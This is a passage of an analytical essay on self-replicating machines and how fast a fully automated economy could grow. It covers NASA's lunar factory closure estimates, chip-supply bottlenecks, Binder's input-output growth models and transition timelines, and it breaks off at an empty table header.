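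Supplied parts can also make reproduction trivial. Freitas and Gilbreath imagine a robot that is complete except for one fuse. A second robot that inserts the fuse has made a copy of itself, but only because someone else did nearly all the work. *Feasibility*, the chapter of the NASA study on engineering, proposes taking this help away in four stages:

1. A robot arm builds a copy of itself from finished parts. The copy must then build another, to prove that it can reproduce too.
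2. The arm also assembles other useful products.
3. It receives only metal bars, sheets and ingots, so it also needs machines that make parts, and it must be able to build those machines.
4. It receives only ore and soil, so it must build mining and chemical equipment as well.

Every machine added in the last two stages has parts of its own. Suppose a factory starts with *n* kinds of part, and making each kind requires on average *r* further kinds that were not yet on the list. If *r* stays the same at each step, the complete list has

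*n* + *nr* + *nr*² + … = *n* / (1 − *r*)

kinds of part, provided *r* is less than 1. With *r* at 0.5 the list doubles in length, and with *r* at 0.9 it becomes ten times as long. If *r* is 1 or more, the list never ends.

The world economy shows that the list is finite. Von Tiesenhausen and Darbro (1980), in *Self-replicating systems*, reasoned that all existing machines contain a finite number of parts, which a finite number of machines can make. But the list may still be enormous. *Feasibility* states that the minimum size of a self-sufficient machine economy is unknown, and nobody seems to have measured it since.

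### Three ways to measure closure

Closure is the share of its parts, materials and energy that a production system can make itself. That share depends heavily on what engineers count.

A one-tonne machine might have 400 kinds of part. Suppose the industry that builds it makes 360 of them and buys the other 40, including chips, sensors and precision bearings, which weigh ten kilograms in total. Closure is then 99% by mass but only 90% by number of part types. If the outside suppliers stop delivering, the industry can't make any working machines.

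Closure by information is the share of the necessary designs, programs and decisions that the system supplies for itself. This share is hard to express as a percentage. A lunar factory that copied all its hardware while engineers on Earth steered it would still lack closure by information. The NASA team added that a factory must also make enough of each part, and make it fast enough.

Space engineers have good reason to measure closure by mass, because launch costs depend on weight. A lunar factory with 96% closure by mass would need only 4% as much cargo as one that imported everything. On Earth, freight is rarely the problem, and mass is a misleading measure because the hardest parts to make are often among the lightest.

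### NASA's lunar factory

The NASA team's main design began with a 100-tonne "seed", roughly the cargo of four Apollo landings. After a year of setting up, it would form a disc 120 metres across. Robots would dig up lunar soil and pave the ground with melted rock. Chemical plants would extract elements from the soil, workshops would cast and cut parts, and a roof of solar cells would supply power. Each year the factory would make another 100 tonnes of its own components, enough for one copy.

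Adding up rough estimates for the subsystems gave a seed of 63 to 146 tonnes that needed 0.5 to 11.5 megawatts.

*Feasibility* cites closure of 90% to 96%, but this range comes from earlier studies of space factories that made other products and did not copy themselves. Earth would supply the remaining 4% to 10% as "vitamin parts", such as microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments.

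The team did calculate closure for chemical elements. For each element, the mass of soil the factory must process to make one kilogram of product is

*R* = *O* / (*E* × *I*)

*O* is the element's share of the product, *I* its share of the soil and *E* the fraction that the chemical plant recovers, which the team assumed to be 93%. Lunar soil is 13.2% iron, so a product that is half iron needs about four kilograms of soil per kilogram. The soil has only 14.4 parts per million of copper, so a product that is 1% copper needs about 750 kilograms of soil per kilogram. Because the same soil can yield every element, the factory needs only as much soil as the scarcest element requires.

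A factory using the same mix of 84 elements as American industry would need 2,984 kilograms of soil per kilogram of product. The team's design used only 18 elements and needed 45 kilograms. In both cases, 14 kilograms of soil or less would provide over 90% of the material, so most of the digging was for the last few percent. Importing those elements might be cheaper, but using more common elements had already cut the digging 66-fold. Redesigning a machine to be easier to make can therefore do more to help a factory make all of its own parts than adding equipment can.

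Machines that have the right elements may still be unable to make the parts. Lunar soil is about 20% silicon, for example, but having silicon is not enough to make a working chip.

### What builders have achieved

RepRap is a family of 3D printers that hobbyists have developed since the mid-2000s to print as many of their own parts as possible. Project Dyson, an unsigned website about space industry, puts their self-replication at about 50%, counting structural parts only. Owners must buy the motors, electronics and metal rods and assemble the printer by hand. Von Neumann's machine, by contrast, could assemble parts but not make them.

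Later space proposals have not led to a working system that makes all of its own parts. In *Bootstrapping Space Industry*, Metzger and colleagues (2013) roughly estimated the mass and time a lunar industry would need before it could sustain itself and expand. They thought most of the missing technology was in robotics and 3D printing. Their estimate is a calculation, so it is not evidence that a working system can make all of its own parts.

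In *Are self replicating machines feasible*, the space engineer Alex Ellery writes that a self-replicating machine needs nearly 100% closure of matter, energy and information, and must make every component as well as the tools for making it. *Vertical Closure Constraint for Self-replicating Machines* (2024) applies this standard to a lunar machine by starting from a list of local materials and designing the chemical processes and printed parts around them.

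*Bridging the silicon gap for autonomous lunar manufacturing*, from Space Settlement Progress, describes a recent design by Yordanov and Sotirov that allows some parts to be imported instead. A central hub holds processors from Earth and the best measuring equipment, while simpler machines do the repetitive work. The system's growth would still depend on deliveries of chips.

### What imported parts do to growth

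If an industry imports even a few percent of its mass, the tonnage it imports rises as it grows. In the NASA team's faster growth scenario, where all the seeds work together on each new one, they would number 12,367 after ten working years and add over 1.2 million tonnes a year. The scenario assumes that the seeds make everything themselves. If they imported 5% by mass, they would need about 62,000 tonnes from Earth that year, or about 2,500 Apollo cargoes.

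The same arithmetic applies to an industry on Earth. If outside parts worth *X* are available each year, and they make up a share *c* of each machine's value, the industry can make machines worth at most *X*/*c* a year.

Suppose outside parts make up 10% of each machine's value and suppliers can provide $1 billion worth a year. Machine output can keep doubling until it reaches $10 billion a year, but then it stops growing. If the machines last ten years, the stock levels off at $100 billion, because all new machines are then replacing worn-out ones. If the outside supply grows by 3% a year, the limit on output does too, and the stock of machines eventually grows at the same rate.

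Raising closure from 90% to 99% would lift the limit on output tenfold, to $100 billion a year. An industry that doubles every year would reach the new limit only 3.3 years after the old one. To keep doubling, the industry must make every part itself, or its suppliers must grow as fast as it does.

The example assumes fixed prices. If the suppliers charged twice as much, their share of each machine's cost would rise, but the industry could build no more machines than before, because output depends more on the number of parts available than on their value.

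### Why chips are the hardest case

A chip shortage would disrupt an automated industry, which would need chips both in its machines and in the data centres that control them. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review (2026) already lists chips in cars, lawn mowers, lifts, traffic lights, tractors and irrigation systems. NASA's design for a 100-tonne seed allotted about three tonnes to making electronics, but a current EUV machine weighs 180 tonnes and performs only one kind of step in chipmaking.

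Chipmaking also relies on many layers of suppliers. Deloitte lists lenses, mirrors, photomasks (the plates that carry the circuit pattern), special gases such as silane, and minerals including gallium and germanium. Each has its own factories, which need equipment from other factories. Even a simple material can be hard to replace. Manufacturers melt silicon in crucibles of very pure quartz, and The Machine Behind AI, an unsigned online guide, reports that 70% to 90% of such quartz comes from one district in North Carolina.

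Silicon for chips can contain at most about one foreign atom in a billion, and the air in a chip factory must be almost free of dust. Small error rates also add up. If a wafer goes through 1,000 steps and each succeeds 99.9% of the time, only 37% of wafers come through without a fault, compared with 90% if each step succeeds 99.99% of the time.

*Why AGI May Not Significantly Accelerate Chip Manufacturing*, by an engineer who develops AI for a Samsung chip factory in the United States, explains why simulation does not remove these faults. A change at step 50 may cause a defect at step 350, and some faults appear only when the factory runs 1,000 wafers a day. The factory's sensors may also miss the cause.

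Factories depend partly on tacit knowledge, the skills and habits that people use but have never written down. Intel reproduced its factories without fully understanding them. Under its Copy Exactly policy, it matched the equipment and settings of a successful plant as closely as it could, because even a difference that seemed harmless might reduce the yield. Von Neumann's copier likewise duplicates instructions without interpreting them. Automated builders could use the same approach, but only if their instructions included every detail that mattered.

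The Samsung engineer predicts that chip output would grow only 20% to 30% faster over the next two to three years, even if AI did all office work at ten times human speed and had capable humanoids to help. Output of advanced chips would grow about 17% or 18% a year instead of 14%, doubling in just over four years instead of five. One reason is that robots have little left to automate inside a modern chip factory, where people mostly maintain and repair the equipment.

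The engineer's account of the production problems is more convincing than the growth forecast, which the engineer calls a guess. The post, written with heavy help from an AI model, also gives ASML's EUV output as 65 machines a quarter in one place and, correctly, 65 a year in another. The 14% baseline depends on how much companies invest today, when memory makers are holding back for fear of overcapacity. Companies would invest far more if demand for chips were much stronger. The engineer would reconsider if ASML went from about 65 machines a year to over 200 within two years. ASML's existing plans would take it to roughly 110 even without AGI.

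### Can a small industry hold back the rest?

Binder disagrees that chips would be the limit. His series of posts, *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), uses American input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. From these he finds the mix of industries that could grow fastest under full automation. Electronics makes up 6.4% of output in that mix, compared with 1.1% today, and data centres make up another 0.5%.

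Under the first post, a commenter suggested that leading-edge chip production might be the main obstacle to doubling everything else, and that doubling it every year with current technology could be difficult. The commenter still thought industry as a whole could grow quickly. Binder, posting as djbinder, replied that chips were a small share of the necessary capital even on pessimistic assumptions, and that industry could make up for long lead times by building more capacity. He was asking how fast an economy could grow once it had the right mix of industries, rather than from today's mix. But he said he had not studied chips in detail and that a larger sector might hide a bottleneck.

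The commenter replied that the question was whether far more spending could speed up such a complex industry, and that the limit might appear at the fourth doubling rather than the first. The model in Binder's second post cannot settle this because it divides the economy into only 71 broad industries.

A small cost share does make overbuilding affordable. Suppose the economy doubles every year and a chip factory takes four years to reach full output, in the middle of the range that TSMC's C.C. Wei gave. Builders must then start enough factories today to meet 16 times today's demand. If they spend evenly over the four years, the unfinished factories will tie up about 4.4 times as much capital as the working ones. If working chip factories make up 1% of all capital, the unfinished ones will take up another 4.4%, which a fast-growing economy could afford.

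But this works only if someone started building four years earlier. Until the first new factories open, extra chips can come only from plants already under construction, conversions and better yields, however much companies spend. The new factories also need lithography machines, so ASML and its suppliers must expand first. The delays add up along the supply chain, and each extra year of delay doubles the capacity that builders must start in advance.

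A part that makes up a small share of a product's cost can still be hard to do without. In 2021, carmakers stopped production lines because they lacked chips that made up a small part of a car's cost. If each robot needs one controller chip, and factories double their output of robot bodies every year while chip output grows by 30%, the number of robots they can finish will soon grow by only 30% a year, and the chip's price will rise until it is no longer a small part of the robot's cost.

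Recent markets show that spending can grow much faster than supply. According to TechInsights' *The Chip Insider*, higher prices have driven most of the growth in chip sales, which are rising by only 11% in constant dollars. In 2024, Bain's *Technology Report* warned that a rise in demand of about 20% would probably cause a shortage. Both reports describe companies that rely on human workers and worry about the next slump, so their findings apply more to the first years of an industrial explosion than to a mature automated economy.

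Binder also tested what would happen if robots cost ten times as much and each job needed ten times as much computing. With factories running at today's hours, the economy's doubling time rose from 1.2 to 2.1 years. This result assumes that enough chips are available to buy, even if they are expensive.

### Making do with older chips

Another reader of Binder's post pointed out that EUV machines might be hard to replicate, but that older kinds of chip would be much easier to make. Motor controllers, power supplies and many sensors already use older chips. Some AI hardware doesn't need EUV either. TSMC made Nvidia's A100 processor, introduced in 2020, with a process that used only the previous generation of lithography. About three A100s match the main calculating speed of one H100, Nvidia's next major design, but together they use 1,200 watts instead of 700.

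An industry that used such processors would need more silicon and more electricity, but it could do without the machine that is hardest to copy. The NASA team made the same kind of trade when it cut its factory from 84 elements to 18. Three times as many processors at 1.7 times the power would fall well within Binder's tenfold test. Older chips still need pure materials, clean rooms and hundreds of steps, so the closure problem would be easier but would remain.

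How well this would work depends on how much computing the robots need. Binder takes his figure from Joseph Carlsmith's estimate of the computing power that could match a human brain, which plausibly ranges over four orders of magnitude. At the middle of the range, a server that costs $425,000, including its share of the data centre, replaces over 100 workers. At the top, where replacing each worker takes 100 times as much computing, it replaces only one or two. Chips would then be a large part of the cost of automation, and tripling the number of processors could be too expensive.

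## How fast would an industry that builds itself grow?

If machines could make all of their own parts, how fast they grew in number would depend on how much equipment they needed for a given output. An industry with $1 billion of equipment might make $1 billion of new equipment a year, after paying for materials and energy. Its payback time, the time it needs to make new equipment worth as much as its existing equipment, would then be one year. If it could make only $100 million of equipment a year, its payback time would be ten years.

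An industry with a payback time of one year doubles in less than a year, because the first new machines start making others before the year is over. If nothing wears out and every new machine starts work immediately, the growth rate is 1 divided by the payback time, so the industry doubles in 0.69 years, or just over eight months. Wear, construction delays and human consumption all lengthen the doubling time.

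### Two rough estimates

Davidson and Hadshar estimated the initial speed of growth in two ways, assuming today's physical technology and plenty of AI to run it. One compares the value of manufacturing's capital with the sector's annual value added, which is its sales minus what it pays other industries for materials and services. This gives a payback time of about a year. Much of the value added goes to wages today, but a fully automated factory could spend that money on more machines.

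The calculation contains two minor errors. It gives both totals in billions of dollars instead of trillions, which leaves their ratio unchanged, and it inverts the ratio, which matters little when the ratio is close to one. A bigger weakness is that manufacturers depend on mines, power stations and builders, whose capital would also have to grow.

The other estimate starts from a robot that costs $100,000 and does $240,000 worth of work a year. Such a robot would earn back its cost in five months. But robots that reproduced without human help would also have to build the factories that make them, which lengthens the payback time to roughly a year.

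Davidson and Hadshar put the initial doubling time "on the order of a year" in their main text, but at "a few years" at the end of their appendix. For comparison, they note that solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have doubled about every two years when demand was strong, and that the world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double. People built all of these, so they show how fast industry can grow with human workers and ordinary investment.

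### Why a robot's own payback time is misleading

The payback time looks even shorter with cheaper robots. *The AI Industrial Explosion* considers a robot that costs $30,000 and replaces labour that costs $30 an hour. If it worked all 8,760 hours of the year, it would do about $260,000 worth of work and pay for itself in six weeks. An economy that reproduced that fast would double every month.

Computing also has a short payback time. Binder's central estimate is that a $425,000 server replaces about 130 workers. He says the server would pay for itself in about a week, but if each worker costs $70,000 a year, as he assumes elsewhere, it would take about 17 days.

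These figures don't apply to the whole economy because a robot needs machines and buildings to work with. If it replaces a machinist, the owner saves a wage, but the workshop makes no more parts than before. To make more parts, someone has to build another workshop. Suppose each $30,000 robot needs $300,000 worth of machines and buildings, and together they add $330,000 of value a year. The payback time for the whole investment is then one year, and it would still be about 11 months if the robot were free.

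The robot's earnings also depend on human labour being scarce. Once robots were plentiful, competition would push the price of an hour's work down towards the cost of providing it. Each new robot would then earn much less than $260,000 a year, even if it did the same amount of work.

### How to calculate the growth of a whole economy

A better calculation has to include every industry that supplies the others. Binder does this with input-output tables, which the economist Wassily Leontief developed in the 1930s. In 1945 Leontief used them to forecast US steel demand in 1950, and came within a couple of percentage points, according to Binder. Military planners later used the method to study how fast industry could switch to making weapons.

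If people consume nothing, an industry's output has three possible uses. Industries use some of it up as materials and energy, some replaces worn-out capital, and the rest becomes new capital. For all industries at once, this gives

*x* = *Ax* + *Dx* + *gBx*

Here *x* is the yearly output of each industry and *g* is the growth rate. *A* gives the inputs each industry uses up per unit of output, such as the steel in a car. *B* gives the capital each industry needs per unit of yearly output, such as the presses in a car plant, and *D* gives how much of that capital wears out each year.

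A hypothetical economy has only two industries, machines and power. Making one unit of machines uses up 0.3 units of machines, as components, and 0.1 units of power. Making one unit of power uses up 0.1 units of each. All capital consists of machines. The machine industry needs 0.6 units of capital for each unit it makes per year, the power industry needs 2.0, and 8% of capital wears out each year.

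Since power can't become capital, the economy needs only enough of it to run the two industries. That works out at one unit of power for every nine units of machines. The nine units of machines go to the following uses:

| Use | Units of machines |
|---|---|
| Components for machines | 2.7 |
| Used up in making power | 0.1 |
| Replacing worn-out capital | 0.6 |
| New capital | 5.6 |

The two industries together need 7.4 units of capital (9 × 0.6 + 1 × 2.0). Adding 5.6 units a year to a stock of 7.4 gives a growth rate of 0.76 a year, so the economy doubles in 11 months.

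If the power industry needed twice as much capital, the total would rise to 9.4 units and the doubling time to 14 months. Power makes up a tenth of this economy's output but uses 27% of its capital. An industry's effect on growth therefore depends more on how much capital it requires, directly and through its suppliers, than on how much it sells.

With hundreds of industries, a computer has to find the right proportions. The Perron–Frobenius theorem guarantees that there is a mix in which every industry can grow at the same rate, and that no other mix can sustain faster growth. This maximum sustainable rate is called the von Neumann growth rate. Today's economy would need years to reach the right mix.

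### Binder's result

Binder applied this method to the American economy of 2017, divided into 398 industries. He combined the input-output tables with official figures on each industry's equipment and buildings, and on how fast they wear out. He then added two industries, one making robots and one running data centres, to replace human workers.

The result depends on how many hours the machines run. Binder's "emergency" case has plants working day and night, as in a war, with normal pauses for maintenance. Another case has every machine running all 168 hours of the week, which is a theoretical maximum. The table shows yearly growth rates as he adds one complication after another:

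| Included in the calculation | Today's hours | Emergency | 168 hours a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.61 | 0.85 | 1.38 |
| Cost of robots and computing | 0.56 | 0.79 | 1.26 |
| Costlier mining and energy | 0.51 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| Construction lags | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| Human consumption | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.57 |

At 0.79 a year, output doubles in just under 11 months. Accounting for costlier mining and construction lags lowers the rate to 0.59, or a doubling every 14 months. Binder thinks a robot economy would probably run its machines for more hours than in the emergency case, but not continuously, so the maximum would lie between 0.59 and 0.95. Machines that run longer may also wear out faster. If all wear rose in line with output, the growth rate would be 0.025 lower in the emergency case and 0.09 lower at 168 hours a week.

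Replacing workers slows growth surprisingly little, by 0.06 a year in the emergency case. Most of the economy's capital would still be buildings and ordinary machinery. Construction and machinery would make up almost 37% of output in the fastest-growing mix, compared with less than 6% today.

A simpler calculation gives a similar answer. American GDP in 2017 was about $19.5 trillion, and Binder counts about $34 trillion of business equipment, buildings and public infrastructure. If all of GDP could become new capital, the stock would grow by 57% a year, or about 50% after subtracting wear. Today's economy grows far more slowly because Americans consume about four fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out capital.

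Trammell and Korinek reach the same conclusion from economic theory. They find that fully automating production would greatly raise the growth rate, because machines could then reproduce themselves. Automating research would speed up growth further, but might not be enough on its own.

### How much would people consume?

The last row of the table accounts for people using some of what the economy makes. In the two-industry economy, if people took half of the 5.6 units available for new capital, growth would halve and the doubling time would rise from 11 months to 22.

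Binder uses a standard economic formula, the Ramsey rule, to choose how much to consume. If *G* is the growth rate with everything reinvested, the best growth rate is

*g* = (*G* − *ρ*) / *η*

The discount rate *ρ* measures how much people prefer having things now to having them later. It is higher if they fear that a war or other catastrophe will stop them from enjoying the future. *η* measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. Binder's figures fit a *ρ* of about 0.1 and an *η* of about 1.5, which would lower the growth rate from a maximum of 0.59 to about 0.32. Output would then double in a little over two years.

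In his later article, Binder says an economy reinvesting half its output would double every 20 months. That implies a maximum growth rate of about 0.83 per year, which is within his range of 0.59 to 0.95. At 0.59, the same economy would double about every 28 months.

Competition could push consumption lower than the formula implies. Binder imagines two countries of equal size that could each grow at 0.8 a year. If one reinvests everything and the other only half, the first has more than twice as much industry after two years. A government that feared its neighbour might therefore reinvest more than its citizens wanted. This assumes that the government can make its citizens accept lower consumption, and that output goes into more factories rather than weapons.

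### How construction lags slow growth

A half-finished factory uses up steel and concrete but produces nothing. In an economy growing at 3% a year, waiting a year for a factory matters little. If the economy doubles every year, the same materials could have produced a second lot of capital in the meantime.

Suppose each unit of capital can produce *a* units of new capital a year, and each new unit takes *L* years to come into use. The capital that starts work today was made *L* years ago, when the economy was smaller by a factor of e^(−*gL*). The growth rate must therefore satisfy

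*g* = *a* e^(−*gL*)

The growth rate appears on both sides because faster growth means more growth is lost during a lag, and that loss slows growth. If *a* is 1 and there is no lag, the growth rate is 1 per year and the economy doubles in just over eight months. A half-year lag reduces the rate to 0.70, and a two-year lag reduces it to 0.43, so the economy doubles in about 19 months.

When construction lags are long, more productive machines raise growth less. With a one-year lag, making capital ten times as productive only about triples the growth rate, from 0.57 to 1.75 per year. Shortening construction then becomes more valuable than getting more out of each machine.

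The full model applies the same idea to each kind of capital. Binder assumes average lags of six months for structures and one month for equipment. Because builders add materials gradually, a six-month lag corresponds to about a year of construction. Most factories take one to two years to build today, and chip plants take much longer. But Tesla finished its Shanghai car plant in 168 days, so a year seems achievable for ordinary factories with robot crews working around the clock.

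Forethought, summarizing a podcast interview with Binder, claims that output would double roughly every year even under heavy regulation. That is a little optimistic if regulation slows construction. With lags of two years for structures and six months for equipment, Binder's emergency growth rate falls from 0.79 to 0.46 per year, and output doubles in about 18 months. Those figures don't yet account for costlier mining.

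Binder leaves out the time customers wait in queues. A large power transformer takes about three months to make, but buyers may wait years for one. In an economy with the right mix of industries, transformer factories would already have expanded to meet demand, but the queues would remain while the economy was still moving toward that mix.

### What if the machines used different methods?

American factories in 2017 used methods that suited expensive workers and cheap loans. In the third part of his series, Binder asks how much faster an automated economy could grow if it used methods better suited to robots, but no new inventions. He starts from a growth rate of 0.68 in the emergency case. This rate uses a separate lag for each industry and assumes that AI cuts the lags to the shortest times anyone has shown to be possible. Like the other figures in that part, it leaves out costlier mining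 and human consumption.

**Removing things that only people need** is the change he is most confident about. Robots don't need offices, canteens, payroll departments or vehicles with driver's cabs. Without them, growth rises to 0.88 a year, and the economy doubles in nine or ten months.

**Shorter-lived equipment** helps because fast growth makes durability less valuable. An economy that doubled every year would be a billion times larger after 30 years, so it would hardly matter whether one of its early machines still worked. Suppose a $100 machine lasts 30 years and a $60 machine that does the same job lasts ten. At 5% interest, the durable machine costs about $8.30 a year in interest and wear, and the cheaper one costs $9. If investors could earn 70% a year by building other machines, the durable machine would cost about $73 a year and the cheaper one $48.

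It is uncertain how much cheaper equipment could get. Engineers can't make a foundation much thinner if it must support the same building, or a power cable much thinner if it must carry the same current. Binder's estimates of what is possible for each kind of equipment came from the AI model Claude, and he says no measurements support them.

**Using more labour and less machinery** would save capital. Binder estimates that robots and computing could replace a worker for about 8% of today's wage, so a factory might use more robots and fewer specialised machines. The gain depends on the elasticity of substitution, which is how easily one input can replace another. Economists have estimated it from fairly small changes in wages, but Binder applies it to a fall of 92% and warns readers not to take the results too seriously.

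He also assumes that AI would bring average plants closer to the best ones. In a typical manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile gets about 50% more output from the same inputs than the average plant. He attributes about a third of the variation to things AI could improve, such as management. With all four changes, the growth rate reaches 1.28 a year, or a doubling in about six and a half months.

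Binder's other approach is based on production methods that American industry has actually used. Input-output tables from 1947 onwards show that older factories needed more workers but less capital. If labour had been free, the 1947 economy could have grown more than twice as fast as the 2017 economy, because later progress consisted largely of replacing workers with machines.

He found 97 industries whose products were similar enough to compare with at least some earlier years. Steel or electricity from 1947, for example, may do the same job as today's, but a 1947 computer would not. A program then chose the best method for each industry from five different years. Using only the most comparable goods and removing what people need, he gets a growth rate of 1.12 a year. Including all 97 industries and the other improvements raises the rate to between 1.69 and 1.84. Overall, he estimates a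 rate of between 1 and 2 a year, or a doubling every four to eight months. If people consumed some of the output, as in the earlier formula, a rate of 1.5 would fall to about 0.93, or a doubling every nine months.

Older methods would make the robots' job harder. A steelworks that employed fifty people instead of five needed them to lift, guide, sort and repair things by hand, which robots still do badly. Redesigning factories to need less dexterity, as Binder suggests elsewhere, often means adding specialised machinery. A factory can't save on both dexterity and machinery in the same step, so the fastest of these growth rates require much better robots than the 2017 methods would.

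### Is the method reliable?

The calculation uses averages from existing factories to predict what new ones will need. New factories could do better than average because builders can copy the best existing plants, or worse because the best mines and building sites are already in use. Binder allows for costlier mining but not for worse sites in other industries.

The way he measures capital could make growth look faster than it would be. He uses its depreciated value, so an old press might count for half its original price. If it still stamps as many car doors as a new one, a company building a new factory with the same output would need about twice as much capital as he counts. In the two-industry economy, if both industries needed 50% more capital, the doubling time would lengthen from 11 months to 17. Growth would still be far faster than it is today.

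If each industry made only one product, measuring goods in dollars would not distort the growth rate. Doubling the price of power would change the numbers in the tables, but the physical quantities would stay the same. The difficulty is that real industries make many products. A dollar spent on machinery might buy part of a lawn mower or part of a precision grinder, and a fast-growing economy would need many more grinders.

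The capital data are also much less detailed than the 398 industries suggest. They cover only about 70 groups of industries, and every industry in a group gets the same capital per dollar of output. A chip factory gets the average for all makers of computers and electronics, although it probably needs far more equipment per dollar of sales than a plant that assembles laptops. The model could therefore miss the chip shortage that some of Binder's readers expect.

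Binder repeated the calculation for 18 wealthy countries, using only 45 industries for each, and found similar growth rates. For the United States, the coarser data gave 0.54 instead of 0.61. The result is therefore not specific to American industry. But these comparisons use the same assumptions, so they can't be used to check whether the assumptions are right.

The model also assumes that any industry can double its output by doubling its inputs. *Why AGI May Not Significantly Accelerate Chip Manufacturing* disputes this for advanced chips, where the knowledge needed to run a plant is hard to copy. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of the arguments for very fast growth, warns more broadly against high confidence in predictions that apply economic models far outside the conditions in which they have worked. Leontief's steel forecast succeeded, but it covered five years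 in an economy of human workers, and nobody has tested input-output tables on an economy that doubles every year.

That review defines explosive growth as world output rising more than 30% above its previous record in a year. Binder's rate of 0.32, after consumption, means growth of about 38% a year, or about 26% at today's operating hours. But Binder counts physical output, while the review counts economic value. Steel production could double without doubling GDP if steel became much cheaper.

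The amount of computing needed to replace a worker is another large uncertainty. If it were at the top of Carlsmith's range for the human brain, the payback time for a server would rise from 17 days to nearly five years, and many servers would wear out or become obsolete before then. An AI that expensive would hardly count as AGI by the usual definition, because it wouldn't be much cheaper than a person. Binder accepts that extremely high computing costs could slow growth, but he expects those costs to fall quickly.

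Moorhouse (2026), in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, interviewed Binder about the series. A reader who reposted the interview on a forum thought Binder had shown that an industrial explosion is possible, but had shown very little about how likely it is. That seems fair, because the calculation assumes full automation and so can't help predict whether robots will learn to repair their own factories.

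Binder published the detailed calculations as forum posts, without peer review. He says he had help from Claude throughout, and that the appendices relied on it heavily and are less polished than the main text. In May 2026 he revised the first post with more realistic assumptions about robots and computing, which moderately lowered the growth rates. Tom Davidson commented on the work, so the similarity between Binder's result and Forethought's is weaker evidence than two fully independent estimates would be. Anyone can check the rough size of the main result by comparing GDP with the capital stock. The range of four to eight months is much harder to check, because it depends on old industrial statistics and on Claude's guesses about how cheaply factories could build their equipment.

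## How long would the change from today's economy take?

An economy with the right mix of industries might double every year or so, but today's economy doesn't have that mix. Most people work in shops, hospitals, schools and offices, which make nothing that could go into a new factory. The industry that makes machine tools, the lathes and presses that shape parts for other machines, is very small. That industry and a few others would have to become many times larger before total output could grow quickly. Robots would also be scarce at first, so people would have to do much of the early work.

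### People working under AI direction

Davidson and Hadshar, in their note for Forethought, expect AI to raise output before robots are good enough to replace workers. Workers could carry phones with cameras and microphones so that an AI could advise them as they worked. The AI could also use recordings from a whole factory to improve the process, or change the plans for several building crews when one fell behind. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) adds that AI could design the first general-purpose robots and manage the people who build them, so the industrial explosion would start fairly gradually.

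Davidson and Hadshar guess that this stage could raise physical output about tenfold. Better instructions would make workers twice as productive, and better planning would make firms three times as productive. Office workers whose jobs AI had taken would move into manual work, which could double output again. Multiplying these factors gives 12, which they round to ten.

A factor of two for individual workers is at the high end. A 1990 review by the psychologists John Hunter, Frank Schmidt and Michael Judiesch found that the best 1% of workers in routine jobs produced about 50% more than the average. To double output, AI would have to make the average worker more productive than nearly all of that top 1%. In a study of about 5,000 customer-support agents by the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, live AI advice increased the number of problems agents solved per hour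 by about 15%, and beginners gained most. A better AI might do more than that early system, but the agents had desk jobs, and physical work also depends on strength and practice.

The factor of three for firms includes some gains already counted, because top firms produce more per worker partly by having better workers. They also have better machines, which advice can't supply. Economists who compare plants with the same inputs put the productivity gap between the average and the 90th percentile at only about 50%. Still, in an experiment by the economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues, free management consulting raised productivity at Indian textile plants by 17% in the first year.

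There would be enough people to double the manual workforce. About 35 million Americans work in production, construction, repair, transport and farming, while around 100 million have management, professional, office or sales jobs. But they would have to share the existing machines. A simple model of this is

*Y* = *M* × *L*^0.6

Here *Y* is output and *L* is effective labour, both as multiples of today's levels, and *M* is the gain from better management. The exponent of 0.6, roughly labour's share of national income, means that each extra worker adds less than the one before. If there were twice as many workers and each were twice as productive, *L* would be 4 and output would be 2.3 times today's. Better management would raise that to 6.9 times if it tripled output, or 3.4 times if it added 50%.

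Night shifts could raise output more than this formula suggests because they use machines that would otherwise stand idle. A furniture factory that works one shift could nearly double its output with a second crew, though a steelworks that already runs day and night could not. An increase of three to seven times is therefore easier to defend than an increase of ten times. The increase would also happen only once, since nobody can double the number of workers every year.

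### Binder's model of the transition

Binder has modelled how an economy could move from today's mix of industries to the fastest-growing one. He starts with a simple case in which investors put a share *i* of the existing economy's output into a separate, fully automated sector each year. That sector reinvests everything it makes. If it grows at a rate *g* and needs *κ* dollars of capital for each dollar of yearly output, it becomes as large as the existing economy, doubling total output, after

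*T* = ln(1 + *gκ*/*i*) / *g*

years. Investing 13% of GDP, about what Americans now spend on equipment, buildings and housing, would double output in about five years. Investing only 0.1% would still double it in about 12. The size of the initial investment matters surprisingly little because the automated sector soon grows mostly from its own output.

Binder's fuller model covers 71 American industries. A planner decides how much each produces and which get new capital. Installed capacity limits each industry's output, and people keep consuming as much as they do today. The planner expands the makers of machinery and metals first, and their output doubles within months because the economy makes so little of either today. Electricity and other utilities take longest, since they are already a large part of the economy and need a lot of capital to expand. Every industry needs energy, so Binder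 uses utilities to measure the economy's size.

If plants run day and night and new capital is productive immediately, utilities double in 2.4 years, again 1.4 years later, and a third time 1.1 years after that. Construction lags and consumption slow the first doubling, as the table shows.

| Share of output invested | Years to double with no lag | Half-year lag | One-year lag |
|---|---|---|---|
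| As much as possible without cutting today's consumption | 2.4 | 4.1 | 5.6 |
| 50% | 2.6 | 4.3 | 5.8 |
| 30% | 3.8 | 5.3 | 6.7 |

With half of output invested and a half-year lag, utilities would double in 4.3 years and again in another 2.3. Investing more than about 70% would bring no further gain, because the industries that make machines could not expand faster. Without lags, utilities would double in under six years even if people consumed 80% of output.

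Converting existing buildings and machines would save a few months at most. Much of today's capital is housing, which is of little use for making steel, and people need most of the rest to produce the goods they already buy.

The model assumes full automation from the first day. Binder points out that this could make his estimates too short, because investors might take time to respond and robot builders would still be learning, or too long, because firms would probably have built many automated plants before machines could do every job. If AI could do all office work but robots still could not repair a factory, Binder's four years would not have started, and the economy could still be in the period of AI-directed human labour.

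Running plants day and night from the start also requires people to work nights, because the model begins with almost no robots. It has more than 20 million by about the fourth year. Former office workers could fill some of the night shifts. If they didn't, today's operating hours would be a better guide to the early years, and at those hours the first doubling takes 4.3 years even without construction lags.

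Real investors would also have to compete for machinery and construction workers, whereas a planner can assign them. Binder therefore expects the prices of physical goods to rise at first, and thinks factories might hire more people during the boom.

### How fast have real economies expanded?

The closest precedents are American war production and China's industrial growth. The doubling times in this table are averages over each period.

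| Expansion | Start | End | Average doubling time |
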